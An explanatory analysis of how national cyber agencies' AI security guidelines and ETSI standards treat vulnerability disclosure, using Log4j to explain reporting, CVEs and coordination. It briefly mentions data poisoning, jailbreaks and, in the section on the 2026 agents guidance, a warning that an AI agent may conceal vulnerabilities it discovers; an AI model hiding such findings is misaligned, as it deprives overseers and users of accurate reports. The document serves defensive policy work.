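# National cyber agencies' guidelines for secure AI development and what they say about disclosing vulnerabilities

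## What is vulnerability disclosure, and which documents apply it to AI?

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to break a system's security. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting vulnerabilities to the people who can fix them, and then making them public so that users can protect themselves. Suppliers find many vulnerabilities themselves, but so do outsiders such as academics, paid testers, customers and hobbyists. A supplier therefore needs a way to receive outside reports and a plan for responding to them. The software industry has long worked on both, and *The vulnerability disclosure ecosystem* (2024), a survey from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), traces the beginnings to 1967.

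Since 2023, national cyber agencies, the government bodies that advise industry and the public on computer security, have been applying vulnerability disclosure to artificial intelligence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the first set of guidelines. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, the UK government and ETSI have since published their own. These texts are mostly about AI security in general, with only a short passage on disclosure. The UK text covers it in a single sentence, which readers will understand only if they already know how vulnerability reports are passed on.

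### How a report travels in ordinary software

In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, discovered a flaw in Log4j, a free, widely used component that keeps logs for Java programs. An attacker who could get a certain string of text into a log could make the program fetch and run any code they chose. Chen reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit whose volunteers maintain Log4j.

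A good report names the product and version, gives steps for reproducing the flaw and explains what an attacker could gain. In its *Disclosure Policy*, GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, undertakes to notify vendors of suspected flaws it finds as soon as practicable, with adequate information, through the vendor's public disclosure address or form. If the vendor has never published an address, the finder has no obvious place to send the report.

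The supplier then acknowledges the report. A finder who hears nothing cannot tell whether an engineer is working on the flaw or a spam filter has caught the message, and may conclude that going public is the only way to get it fixed. Staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the flaw, working out which versions have it and judging how urgent it is. Many suppliers score severity from 0 to 10 using the public Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Plenty of reports are closed at this stage because they are duplicates or describe intended behaviour. The reporting channel and the steps up to this point make up an organisation's intake.

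If the flaw is real, engineers write and test a fix. The finder normally keeps quiet until the fix is ready, and the finder and the supplier agree when and how to publish. This process is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The timing is hard to choose because attackers read public notices too, so publishing early tells them what to attack. But someone else may already have found the flaw, in which case waiting leaves users exposed without their knowing it. Many finders therefore set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives suppliers 90 days.

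The flaw is made public in an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, the users it affects and what they should do. The flaw also gets a CVE identifier, its number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign these numbers, and many of them are suppliers numbering flaws in their own products. The flaw Chen discovered is CVE-2021-44228. By using that number, a hospital's IT department, the maker of its scanning tool and a government agency know they are discussing the same flaw.

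Coordination over the Log4j vulnerability lasted only about two weeks. Working attack code was public by 9 December, just as Apache was releasing the fix, and many companies then had to find out which of their products contained Log4j.

### Policies, coordinators and the two ISO standards

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a public statement of how outsiders can report a security flaw to an organisation and what the organisation will do with the report. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes the core of such a policy as instructions for reporting flaws and timelines for acknowledging and resolving them. Its example for a freely downloadable language model is a contact email address and a commitment to respond within 48 hours. Organisations without a policy can start with the NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit, which ETSI cites.

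Most policies also cover which products and websites are in scope, what a finder may not do while testing (such as copy customers' data or knock a service offline), and when the organisation expects to publish. Some contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against a researcher who stays within the stated rules. Some companies also pay for reports, through what is called a bug bounty, but a disclosure policy doesn't have to include one.

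Sometimes the finder and the supplier cannot reach each other, or they disagree about how serious the flaw is or when to publish. A coordinator is a third party, often a national cyber agency, that steps in to help. Its staff review the report, find the right person at the supplier, pass on the details, without the finder's name if necessary, and help the two sides agree on a publication date. When several suppliers have the same flaw, they contact all of them, so that one company's advisory does not expose the customers of another. A coordinator usually cannot force a supplier to fix anything, but it can publish the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988, normally discloses a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the supplier has a fix.

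Two international standards set out the process in detail. ISO/IEC 29147, last revised in 2018, covers how an organisation deals with outsiders, including how it receives reports, what its disclosure policy contains, how it works with coordinators and what information goes into an advisory. ISO/IEC 30111, last revised in 2019, covers how staff handle a report internally. They verify the flaw, look for its cause, develop and test a remedy, release it and watch for problems afterwards, with responsibility for each job decided in advance. An organisation that followed only ISO/IEC 29147 could receive reports but have nobody assigned to act on them. ETSI's AI guide recommends ISO/IEC 29147 for the disclosure policies of fraud-detection systems and large language model platforms, but does not list ISO/IEC 30111 in that entry.

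### Requirements, recommendations and incidents

In the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" something that is possible. The Code is voluntary, so its requirements bind only organisations that claim to follow it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European Standard that grew out of the Code, uses "shall" and "should" in the same way. ETSI bans "must" from its documents except in direct quotations. Its AI guide offers examples and sets no requirements of its own, so "shall" is not among the defined verbs listed at the front.

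An incident is an event that harms security, whereas a vulnerability is a weakness that makes such harm possible. In one of ETSI's examples, a fraud-detection model shows a 20 per cent spike in fraud signals, and the team investigates, finds skewed entries in recent training data and goes back to an earlier version of the model. That is an incident. If, a month before any harm occurred, a researcher had warned the team that outsiders could insert records into the training data, the warning would have been a vulnerability report.

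The UK government covers vulnerability disclosure and incident management in separate provisions, with the disclosure policy in 6.4 and plans for managing and recovering from incidents in 6.5. People handling an incident are trying to contain damage that has already begun and may have only hours, while people handling a vulnerability report are trying to release a fix before any damage starts and must keep the outsider who reported it informed. The boundary is less clear for AI. ETSI covers jailbreaks (inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent) under incident planning, and specialists disagree about whether a disclosure policy should cover reports of them too.

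### Why AI flaws fit the routine badly

Vulnerability disclosure is harder for AI systems because their behaviour comes from data, fixing them may require retraining, and one model can be part of many products.

NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* define machine learning applications partly as software that finds patterns in data without a human having explicitly programmed the rules. Apache's volunteers could fix Log4j by changing the lines of code that caused the flaw, but a trained model may have no such lines, and often nobody can say which part of it produced a bad output. This makes triage harder. Suppose a researcher reports that someone has planted false material on web pages that AI companies collect for training, an attack called data poisoning. A supplier can check whether it collected those pages only if it recorded what it collected and when. The UK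 government recommends keeping such records for this purpose, and it expects that poisoning will usually be discovered after training, if at all.

Fixing the flaw is harder too. Restoring a backup deals with some attacks, but ETSI accepts that this won't always be possible and that the supplier may have to train a new model. Even a smaller repair can have side effects. NCSC and CISA point out that changes to data, models or prompts can change how the whole system behaves, and they advise providers to treat major updates like new versions. The supplier therefore has to retest the repaired model, and customers may want to do the same. Some flaws will never get an update, and the UK government requires Developers to have contingency plans for them. A 90-day deadline is much better suited to a software patch than to a training run with an uncertain result.

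When many products use the same model, someone who finds a flaw may not know whom to report it to. NCSC and CISA say that having just one provider and one user is increasingly uncommon, because providers build other companies' models, data and remote services into their own systems. The chatbot in ETSI's guide is typical, because its makers reach the underlying language model through another company's interface. A researcher who gets this chatbot to leak data may have found a flaw in the chatbot or in the model. If the flaw is in the model, other products that use the model may share it, and the chatbot's makers cannot fix it themselves. Log4j was also used in many products, but companies that used it could install the fixed version themselves, whereas a company that rents access to a model has to wait for the model's owner to fix it.

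### The documents, 2023 to 2026

NCSC and CISA published the Joint Guidelines in November 2023 with 21 partner bodies, including ones from Chile, Japan and Singapore. In October 2024, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its own *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems*. The Guidelines set out principles, and the Companion Guide collects practical measures. The OECD's database of AI policies classes Singapore's Guidelines as non-mandatory but strongly encouraged.

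The UK government published its Code on 31 January 2025. It had planned from the start to submit the text to ETSI as the basis for a global standard, and 80 per cent of respondents to its 2024 call for views endorsed the plan. In April 2025 ETSI issued a technical specification, TS 104 223, the first version of *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and the guide followed in May. ETSI adopted the European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards.

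The newest document is the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to the 2024 texts. It covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

These bodies write for different readers. NCSC and CISA address the "provider", which develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The UK government and ETSI distinguish Developers, who create or adapt a model or system, from System Operators, who embed or deploy one in their own infrastructure. Singapore's agency addresses the system owner, the organisation responsible for an AI system in use. A bank that adapts an open model and runs it in its own fraud department would fill all four roles. A shop that buys a ready-made chatbot is a System Operator under the UK government and ETSI texts and a system owner under Singapore's,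 but probably not a provider.

| Date | Document | Issuer | Addressee | Legal status | Disclosure passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Joint Guidelines | NCSC and CISA, with 21 partner bodies | Providers of AI systems | Non-binding guidance | Unnumbered; section 4, "Collect and share lessons learned" |
| October 2024 | Singapore Guidelines | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | System owners | Non-mandatory guidance | Operations and maintenance stage, item on a vulnerability disclosure process |
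| January 2025 | UK Code | UK government | Developers and System Operators | Voluntary code of practice | Provision 6.4 |
| April 2025 | TS 104 223 | ETSI | Developers and System Operators | Voluntary technical specification | Provision 5.2.2-4 |
| May 2025 | TR 104 128 | ETSI | Organisations applying TS 104 223 | Technical report with examples, no requirements | Clause 6.6.4 |
| December 2025 | EN 304 223 | ETSI | Developers and System Operators | Voluntary European Standard | Provision 5.2.2-4 |
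| June 2026 | Singapore addendum on AI agents | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | System owners using AI agents | Guidance, released for public consultation | Read with the 2024 item |

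## What do the 2023 international guidelines ask of AI developers?

The Joint Guidelines cover vulnerability disclosure in one 85-word paragraph, under the heading "Collect and share lessons learned". The paragraph addresses a channel for reports, permission for researchers to test, public notices and repairs. A provider can follow all of it without publishing a disclosure policy, naming a contact, meeting a deadline or telling any agency about a flaw.

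### Authors and readers

Twenty-three bodies from 18 countries signed the Joint Guidelines. Three are American (CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI), and Estonia, Japan and Poland have two each. NCSC and CISA also acknowledge 17 outside contributors, 11 of them companies or parts of companies: Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Scale AI. Meta and Amazon are not listed. The contributors also include Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses the CERT Coordination Center, so the agencies had access to expert advice on disclosure.

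The guidelines are mainly for providers that use a hosted model or reach one through an external API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. CISA announced that the guidelines apply to all types of AI system, not just the most advanced. The typical reader is therefore a company building a product on a model it may not own, while several contributors to the guidelines make such models. The company building the product can receive vulnerability reports and publish notices, but it often cannot repair the model. The paragraph on disclosure does not distinguish between these companies and the ones that make the models.

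Each item in the guidelines is worded as something the provider already does ("You maintain open lines of communication"). NCSC and CISA call the contents "considerations and mitigations" and do not separate requirements from recommendations, though the UK government later did so in its Code. A provider with little money for security therefore cannot tell from the guidelines whether publishing notices should take priority over joining an information-sharing group.

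### The paragraph, clause by clause

The guidelines ask providers to take part in information-sharing communities and to collaborate with industry, academia and governments. A company could join an information sharing and analysis centre, through which firms in one sector exchange warnings. It could also contribute a case study to MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on machine learning that the agencies list as further reading. However, the guidelines ask providers to share only "best practice", and only "as appropriate". This clause doesn't oblige a company to tell a government about a particular flaw. A company could meet it by giving a conference talk on protecting training data without disclosing an unfixed flaw in its own product.

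The guidelines ask providers to keep lines of communication open for feedback on security, both inside and outside the organisation. A data scientist who notices something wrong with a training set should know whom to tell, and someone outside should be able to find an address for reporting problems. The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* recommends a clear, simple and secure process that defines how the organisation will respond. A provider that followed the toolkit would easily meet this clause.

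A provider could also meet it with much less, because the agencies ask for "feedback" and many chatbots already have a feedback button. Such a button is a poor substitute for a separate vulnerability reporting channel. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a general guide for software suppliers, advises keeping vulnerability reports apart from customer support, because support staff may overlook a report, undervalue it or disclose it by accident. The 2023 paragraph doesn't include this advice. It also omits two other recommendations from CISA and its four partner agencies: publishing a security.txt file, which gives contact details and policies in a format that people and machines can read, and acknowledging each report within a set period, such as two to three business days.

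The open lines of communication that the guidelines ask for include "providing consent to security researchers to research and report vulnerabilities". This is the most demanding clause, since it asks providers to give permission in advance. A provider would have to state which systems researchers may test, which methods are off limits and how far they may go after finding a vulnerability. CISA suggests prohibiting malware, copying or deleting data, and attacks that take a service offline. How well such consent protects a researcher in court depends on its wording and on local law.

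The consent clause in the 2023 guidelines covers research and reporting but not publishing, and the consent need not be public or open to everyone. A provider could invite ten researchers, have them sign non-disclosure agreements and reasonably claim to have met the clause. In the much stricter 2026 guide, CISA wants participation open to the public and tells suppliers to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements.

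Consent is also in tension with other advice in the Joint Guidelines. NCSC and CISA ask providers to put controls on the query interface that detect and block attempts to extract confidential information, and they suggest watching for adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model misbehave. A researcher checking whether a model leaks its training data will send exactly the queries that such controls should stop, and may lose their account partway through the work. For the consent to be of much use, the provider would need to register test accounts or at least give its abuse team instructions about such research, but the agencies offer no advice on this.

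The guidelines ask providers to escalate issues to the wider community "when needed", for example by publishing bulletins (usually called advisories) in response to vulnerability disclosures. The provider decides when this is needed. Because the example concerns responses to disclosures, it does not clearly cover flaws found by the provider's own testers. CISA later closed that gap by asking suppliers to assign CVE identifiers to flaws in their products, whether insiders or outsiders discovered them. It also warns suppliers against fixing flaws without disclosing them.

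Silent fixes are particularly easy with a hosted model, because the provider can change it without customers installing anything. In the Joint Guidelines, NCSC and CISA also ask providers to support users through model changes, for example with versioned APIs, which let customers know which version of a model they are using. A bulletin could then name the affected version, though the agencies do not connect versioning with bulletins.

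The guidelines ask providers to "mitigate and remediate issues quickly and appropriately". Mitigating a flaw means limiting the harm, perhaps by filtering the inputs that trigger it. Remediating it means removing the cause, which for a model may mean retraining. The guidelines set no deadline, which is defensible because they cover every kind of machine learning, and a deadline that suited a spam filter would be wrong for a large language model. Leaving out the person who found the flaw is harder to defend. The passage doesn't mention acknowledging a report, keeping its author informed or agreeing a publication date, so it covers disclosure but not coordination with the finder. It doesn't mention coordinators either, though CISA is one.

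### A catalogue that does not exist

The bulletins should include "detailed and complete common vulnerability enumeration". No catalogue has that name, and the phrase seems to combine the names of two real ones, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) and Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A CVE identifier refers to one particular flaw, while a CWE number refers to a type of mistake that can occur in many products, such as improper input validation (CWE-20). CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks such types.

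Each reading would require different work from an AI provider. The provider can get a CVE identifier only for a flaw that counts as a vulnerability under the CVE Program's rules. To assign a CWE number, it must know the flaw's root cause, which it may never find for a trained model.

The term probably refers to CVE. The agencies had been pressing software makers to publish complete and accurate CVE records since earlier in 2023, and "detailed and complete" describes a record better than a CWE category. The distinction may matter little in practice, because CISA now tells suppliers to fill in the CWE field of each CVE record to show the root cause, so a complete record contains both.

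CISA thinks AI companies have been slow to take up this part of the advice. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, reports an April 2026 speech by Lindsey Cerkovnik, who runs the agency's vulnerability coordination branch. She said AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme. The article gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, both of which had contributed to the Joint Guidelines two and a half years earlier.

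### Disclosure and incidents in separate places

The guidelines cover disclosure in the last paragraph of their fourth and final section, on operation and maintenance. Incident procedures come earlier, in the section on deployment, where NCSC and CISA call for response, escalation and remediation plans, offline backups and trained responders. Separating the two topics is reasonable, but a provider that follows the guidelines in order will reach disclosure only once its system is running, even though outsiders can start testing it on launch day.

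The incident item also advises providers to train the people who respond to incidents and to reassess their plans regularly. There is no matching advice for the people who read vulnerability reports. When a report reveals that attackers are already using a flaw, its readers have to pass it to the incident team at once, but neither item covers that handover.

### Where the paragraph comes from

The paragraph is short partly because the agencies expected providers to read the Secure by Design principles as well. NCSC and CISA urge providers to follow these principles, which CISA and partner agencies first published in April 2023 as *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. The three principles are to take ownership of customers' security, embrace "radical transparency and accountability", and organise the company so that its leaders treat security as a priority. The Joint Guidelines repeat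 all three. Disclosure falls under the second, and *Data Security*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, lists publishing vulnerability disclosure policies among the recommendations for that principle.

The general advice for software already included publishing a policy. The AI guidelines weaken this to "open lines of communication", but keep the consent for researchers and the concern for complete records. Many providers presumably read only the AI guidelines and miss the fuller advice they cross-reference.

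CISA staff had been blunter in August 2023. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring argued that AI is a type of software and that its makers should apply the security practices the software industry already expects, including vulnerability management. They wrote that AI engineers "must institute vulnerability identifiers", such as CVE. The November guidelines mention identifiers only as an example, after the words "when needed".

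Their case rests on how attackers behave. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can craft an input that fools it, but can also break into the server it runs on through an ordinary, well-known flaw. Lai and Spring conclude that AI-specific problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. This is a good argument for applying ordinary disclosure to the software around a model. It is weaker for the model itself, and they admit that inputs which force a wrong classification differ in practice from ordinary input validation problems, even if the concepts are similar.

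### What the agencies have published since

The next joint texts on AI had narrower subjects. The US National Security Agency's AI centre, with CISA and others, wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which CISA describes as guidance for organisations that deploy and operate AI systems developed elsewhere. These organisations will send vulnerability reports to suppliers more often than they receive them. *AI Data Security*, a 2025 information sheet, covers the data that developers use to train and run AI systems.

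*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide to AI agents, is a better comparison because it addresses developers as well as operators and covers a system from design to operation. Australia's national cyber agency, ASD's ACSC, wrote it with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. All six had signed the Joint Guidelines, but the new guidance omits the 2023 clauses on disclosure. It has no item on receiving outside reports, permitting research or publishing advisories. The closest is a recommendation to work with major AI developers and governments on compiling threat information, which concerns attackers and their techniques more than flaws in one's own product. The guidance mentions reporting vulnerabilities only once, in a warning that an AI agent may conceal those it discovers.

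Specific advice on disclosing vulnerabilities in AI agents would be useful, even though ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, which already cover disclosure, and list the Joint Guidelines as a further resource. Existing frameworks also cover credentials, permissions and logs, yet the agencies give pages of specific advice on those. The agencies observe that an agent may act differently on identical prompts, and that risks often come from the interaction of components rather than a single flaw. Someone who finds such a problem will struggle to reproduce it, and the supplier may not know which component to name in an advisory.

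Meanwhile, the agencies' general advice on disclosure became much stronger. In July 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency published a guide with Japan's computer emergency response centre and the Dutch and UK cyber agencies.

| | Joint Guidelines, November 2023 | AI agents guidance, May 2026 | General disclosure guide, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disclosure policy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Published on the supplier's website |
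| Permission for researchers | Consent to research and report | Not mentioned | Safe harbour, with sample wording |
| Acknowledgement of reports | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Within a set period, such as two to three business days |
| Time to fix and publish | "Quickly and appropriately" | Not mentioned | Time frames in the policy, at lengths the supplier chooses |
| Public notice | Bulletins, "when needed" | Not mentioned | Advisory without login or paywall, and a CVE record |
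| Notice to an agency | Not required | Not required | Not required, but agencies can act as intermediaries |

An AI provider will therefore find more practical advice on disclosure in a guide that never mentions AI. The guide is for software manufacturers and online service providers, which surely include companies that sell access to a model. Some of its advice will still suit AI models poorly. For instance, CISA recommends sending a fix to the researcher for validation, but a few successful tests are weak evidence that a fix works when the model may answer differently next time. The NSA (2026) acknowledged in its press release that disclosure practices should adapt to new technologies, but did not name any.

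The 2023 text appears not to have changed. The web edition from ASD's ACSC (2023) gives 27 November 2023 as the date of both first publication and last update. When the text came out, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI* (Claire W, 2023), a post on the NCSC's blog, promised that the NCSC and CISA would review it regularly. The agencies have not withdrawn it, since the agents guidance still recommended it in May 2026.

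## What do the UK Code of Practice and the ETSI standard require?

Under provision 6.4 of the UK Code, Developers and System Operators "shall implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure ...". The European Standard repeats this requirement word for word in provision 5.2.2-4, as did the April specification that preceded it (ETSI, 2025). The Joint Guidelines, on which the UK government based its Code, had asked only for open lines of communication.

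Neither document gives further detail on what the policy should contain. An organisation could therefore publish one without saying when it will reply to someone who reports a flaw, or whether it will tell customers about the flaw. The UK government and ETSI have set out such details in a guide to the Code and in rules for other kinds of technology.

### Who needs a policy, and what kind

Developers and System Operators must both publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, so a shop that buys a ready-made chatbot has the same duty as the company that built it. The UK government also counts individuals as Developers, so a hobbyist who adapts an open model and claims to follow the Code must publish a policy too. The Code is not meant for academics who build systems purely for research, and it is unlikely to cover companies that sell models without developing or deploying them.

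It is easy to check whether an organisation has published a policy. "Implement" presumably means that staff also carry it out, so a company that publishes a policy but doesn't read the reports it receives would not comply. Neither the government nor ETSI defines "clear", "accessible" or "vulnerability". "Accessible" could mean that anyone can find the policy without logging in, or that people with disabilities can read it. In its AI guide, ETSI suggests the second meaning for some other documents, which it expects to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines.

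The Code of Practice puts its disclosure provision under the principle on securing infrastructure, in the development phase. This is an improvement on the Joint Guidelines, which leave disclosure until the system is in operation.

System Operators must also log system and user actions, partly to support "vulnerability remediation". If a researcher reports a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal customers' data, the operator can search its logs for anyone else who has used it. Organisations "should" encourage staff to report security risks, but this is not mandatory, so a company could meet every requirement with a reporting channel for outsiders and none for its own data scientists.

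Provision 6.6 recommends that contracts with cloud providers support "the above requirements", which include the disclosure policy. A company could cite this when asking its cloud provider to pass on vulnerability reports. The government's guide to the Code does not suggest this use, and its contract examples cover topics such as encryption, data retention and incident response.

### What the government changed after consultation

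The UK government published a draft of the Code in May 2024, in *A Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*. The draft was more demanding than the final Code in two places. Draft provision 6.3 asked for an "effective" vulnerability disclosure process, and draft provision 11.2.1 asked Developers to escalate issues to the wider community when they could not provide an update. The escalation idea came from the Joint Guidelines.

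To judge whether a process for handling reports is effective, an assessor would need to know how many reports came in, how quickly staff answered them and how many flaws they fixed. The final wording is easier to assess because most of it concerns a published policy. It is also easier to satisfy, because only the word "implement" still covers what staff do when a report arrives.

The UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) explains many of the revisions but not this one, noting only that the old provision 6.3 is now 6.4. Some respondents had suggested changes to the draft provision, but the government did not publish their proposals. It listed them among the themes that fewer than 15 per cent of respondents raised. Of the 102 people and organisations that answered the question on the infrastructure principle as a whole, 87 per cent supported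 it.

The government explains dropping escalation by saying that it refined the old 11.2.1, now 11.1.1, "to provide further clarity" on what it expects when a Developer cannot provide an update. But the revision also changed the duty. Developers must now have "mechanisms and contingency plans to mitigate security risks", which they can have without telling the public. Suppose a company finds that a certain kind of input always defeats its model's protections, and it can filter the most common versions but cannot remove the cause. The draft would have required it to tell others, including developers whose models might have the same weakness. Under the final provision, the filter and a plan for when it fails could be enough. A separate provision still requires the company to warn the System Operators that use its model.

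Officials do not seem to have regarded either revision as important. The NCSC's slides about the Code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, list the main changes as a new principle on disposing of AI systems, a closer focus on AI security, revised stakeholder groups and the implementation guide.

One of those changes did widen the disclosure requirement. The draft defined Developers as those who create a model or system. In the final Code, the UK government added those who adapt one, to reflect the open-source market. A company that further trains a free model on its own data now clearly needs a disclosure policy as a Developer, even if other organisations run the resulting model.

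The government's general reason for keeping the Code short was to avoid being prescriptive. It declined to add sub-provisions and removed specific time periods from the provisions on staff training. The evidence of public support for this approach is weaker than the government suggests. When it asked whether the draft gave enough detail, 45 per cent of 107 respondents said yes, 32 per cent said no and 23 per cent did not know. The government called the 45 per cent "a majority". Even among those who said yes and explained their answer, the most common comment was a request for more detail or guidance.

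The Code covers everyone from a single hobbyist to a company selling access to a large language model. This range is a good argument against fixed deadlines, as it was for the Joint Guidelines, but it doesn't explain leaving out a contact address, which is easy to publish and which every organisation needs to receive reports.

### The guide's four examples

In response to the requests for detail, the government commissioned a separate guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos. Officials from the government's technology department (DSIT) and the NCSC reviewed each version. The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* names a threat for each provision, suggests measures and applies them to four kinds of organisation. The threat for provision 6.4 is that without a policy, vulnerabilities may go unreported and the organisation may patch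 them late or never. The suggested policy explains how to report vulnerabilities and includes timelines for acknowledging and resolving them.

| Scenario | Organisation | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app | Builds a chatbot on another company's language model, which it reaches through an API | Develop it with the NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit |
| Fraud detection | A mid-size software company that trains an open-access model further and hosts the result | Comply with ISO/IEC 29147:2018 |
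| LLM provider | A technology company that sells API access to its own large language model | Similar to fraud detection |
| Open-access LLM | A small organisation that develops a model for specific uses, such as legal work, and may release it openly | Publish it on the organisation's website, with a contact email and a commitment to respond within 48 hours |

The examples vary by type of system more than by size of organisation. Large enterprises, small retailers, hospitals and local councils all appear under the chatbot scenario, so they get the same NCSC toolkit. That suits a small retailer, but a hospital or large enterprise could probably manage the fuller ISO standard.

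The only number in the entry is for the smallest organisation, a small team that gives away its model and promises to respond within 48 hours, including at weekends unless its policy says otherwise. The entry gives no figure for the company selling access to a large language model, though that company can afford staff on call. The 48 hours cover only the response, so the team could acknowledge a report in that time and take a year to act on it.

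ISO/IEC 29147 does not supply the missing figure. The only element it requires in a disclosure policy is the organisation's preferred way of being contacted. It recommends stating what a finder can expect to hear from the organisation, and a disclosure timeline is optional. An LLM provider could therefore follow Sotiropoulos's suggestion to comply with the ISO standard and still lack the timelines he recommends in the same entry.

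Elsewhere in the guide, he does suggest deadlines for repairs. Under the supply-chain principle, the makers of the chatbot patch critical vulnerabilities in third-party components within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30 days. Someone else has usually already written a fix for those flaws. When an outsider reports a flaw in the company's own system, engineers still have to find the cause, and he lets the company set the timeline.

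The guide puts some outside reports under incident management instead. In its example of an open-access model, community members report poisoned training data, and the developers stop accepting contributions, check the datasets and go back to an earlier version of the model. Sotiropoulos also lists the NCSC's toolkit among the references for incident plans. Treating poisoned data as an incident makes sense once it has affected the model, but the person who reports it may not know whether it has. An organisation that follows the guide therefore needs one address for both vulnerability and incident reports, and someone who can tell them apart.

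None of these examples is binding. Sotiropoulos says organisations can meet the Code in other ways, and he leaves compliance checks to the standards bodies. He exempts some organisations from particular measures, such as limits on API requests, which he marks as not applicable to the open-access model, but he exempts none from having a disclosure policy.

### What the NCSC's toolkit contains

The NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit is the most practical source for the chatbot's makers. It was released in September 2020 for organisations without a disclosure process, and it has three parts.

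The first covers communication with finders. The NCSC recommends a dedicated email address or secure web form, because a finder who has to go through a switchboard or a sales team may give up. Staff should reply promptly, thank the finder and ask for any further information they need. They should not force the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement. After fixing the flaw, they should tell the finder, who may want to test the fix, and consider thanking the finder publicly.

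The second part is about the policy, which should cover how to make contact, how to send details securely, what to put in a report, what will happen next and which systems are in scope. The toolkit includes an example for organisations to copy, which promises a response within five working days and aims for triage within ten. It also asks finders not to enquire about progress more than once every 14 days. If the makers of the chatbot used this example, they would promise a slower first reply than the small open-access team in the guide, which promises one in two days.

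The third part is security.txt, a small file of contact details that CISA also recommends. An organisation puts it in a standard folder on its website so that people and scanning tools can find it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, set out the format in April 2022. The format requires an expiry date so that finders do not rely on outdated contact details.

Most of this suits AI systems reasonably well. A chatbot usually runs on a website, where a researcher can look for the security.txt file. Contact details are harder to find for an open-access model, because people download it from a public model hub and may never visit the developer's site. The hub's security.txt file leads to the hub's security team, who did not train the model. It would be better for the developer to repeat the contact details in the model's documentation, but neither the toolkit nor the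 guide mentions this.

The example policy also needs adapting for AI, because its list of unwelcome reports and its rules for testing assume ordinary websites. The makers of a chatbot would have to decide for themselves whether to accept reports of prompts that make it ignore its instructions.

### What ETSI did with the guide

The government submitted the guide to ETSI, which published it in May 2025 as TR 104 128. ETSI barely changed the entry on disclosure, keeping the threat, the suggested measure, all four examples and both references. It spelled "organization" with a z and changed "may go unreported" to "can go unreported", because its drafting rules reserve "may" for permission.

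ETSI published its own guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, TR 103 838, in 2022, but the AI guide's entry on disclosure does not cite it. In the opening pages of the AI standard, ETSI asks readers who find a security vulnerability in the document to report it through its own "Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) program", but its disclosure provision for AI developers does not mention coordination.

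ETSI's European Standard lists no normative references, the documents that a reader needs in order to apply a standard. It lists the AI guide as an informative reference, which ETSI says is not necessary for conformance, and does not list ISO/IEC 29147 as either kind. A company can therefore conform to the provision without having read the guide or the ISO standard, and an assessor has no basis in the text for insisting on the contents of either.

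### How the rules for consumer devices differ

An earlier ETSI standard, EN 303 645, has a more specific requirement. The standard covers internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras, smart speakers and baby monitors. Provision 5.2-1 requires manufacturers to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy with at least contact information for reporting issues, and timelines for acknowledging a report and for giving status updates until the issue is resolved.

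The manufacturer chooses how long those timelines are. A small firm can promise an acknowledgement in ten days and a large one in two, provided each tells finders what to expect. ETSI specified what the policy should contain without setting one deadline for everybody. The UK government could have done the same in the AI Code and still kept its provision to two sentences.

The device standard also recommends that manufacturers act on disclosed vulnerabilities "in a timely manner". ETSI explains that the time needed varies a great deal, that 90 days is conventional for a software fix and that hardware can take considerably longer. The AI standard has no similar note about retraining models, though one would help AI developers.

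ETSI also publishes test cases for each provision of the device standard, in TS 103 701. For the disclosure policy, the assessor checks that anyone can reach it, for example on a website without logging in, and that it contains the contact information and the timelines. These tests are simple because the provision lists what to look for. An assessor of the AI provision would have to decide what makes a policy "clear", and two assessors could reasonably disagree about a page that gives only an email address.

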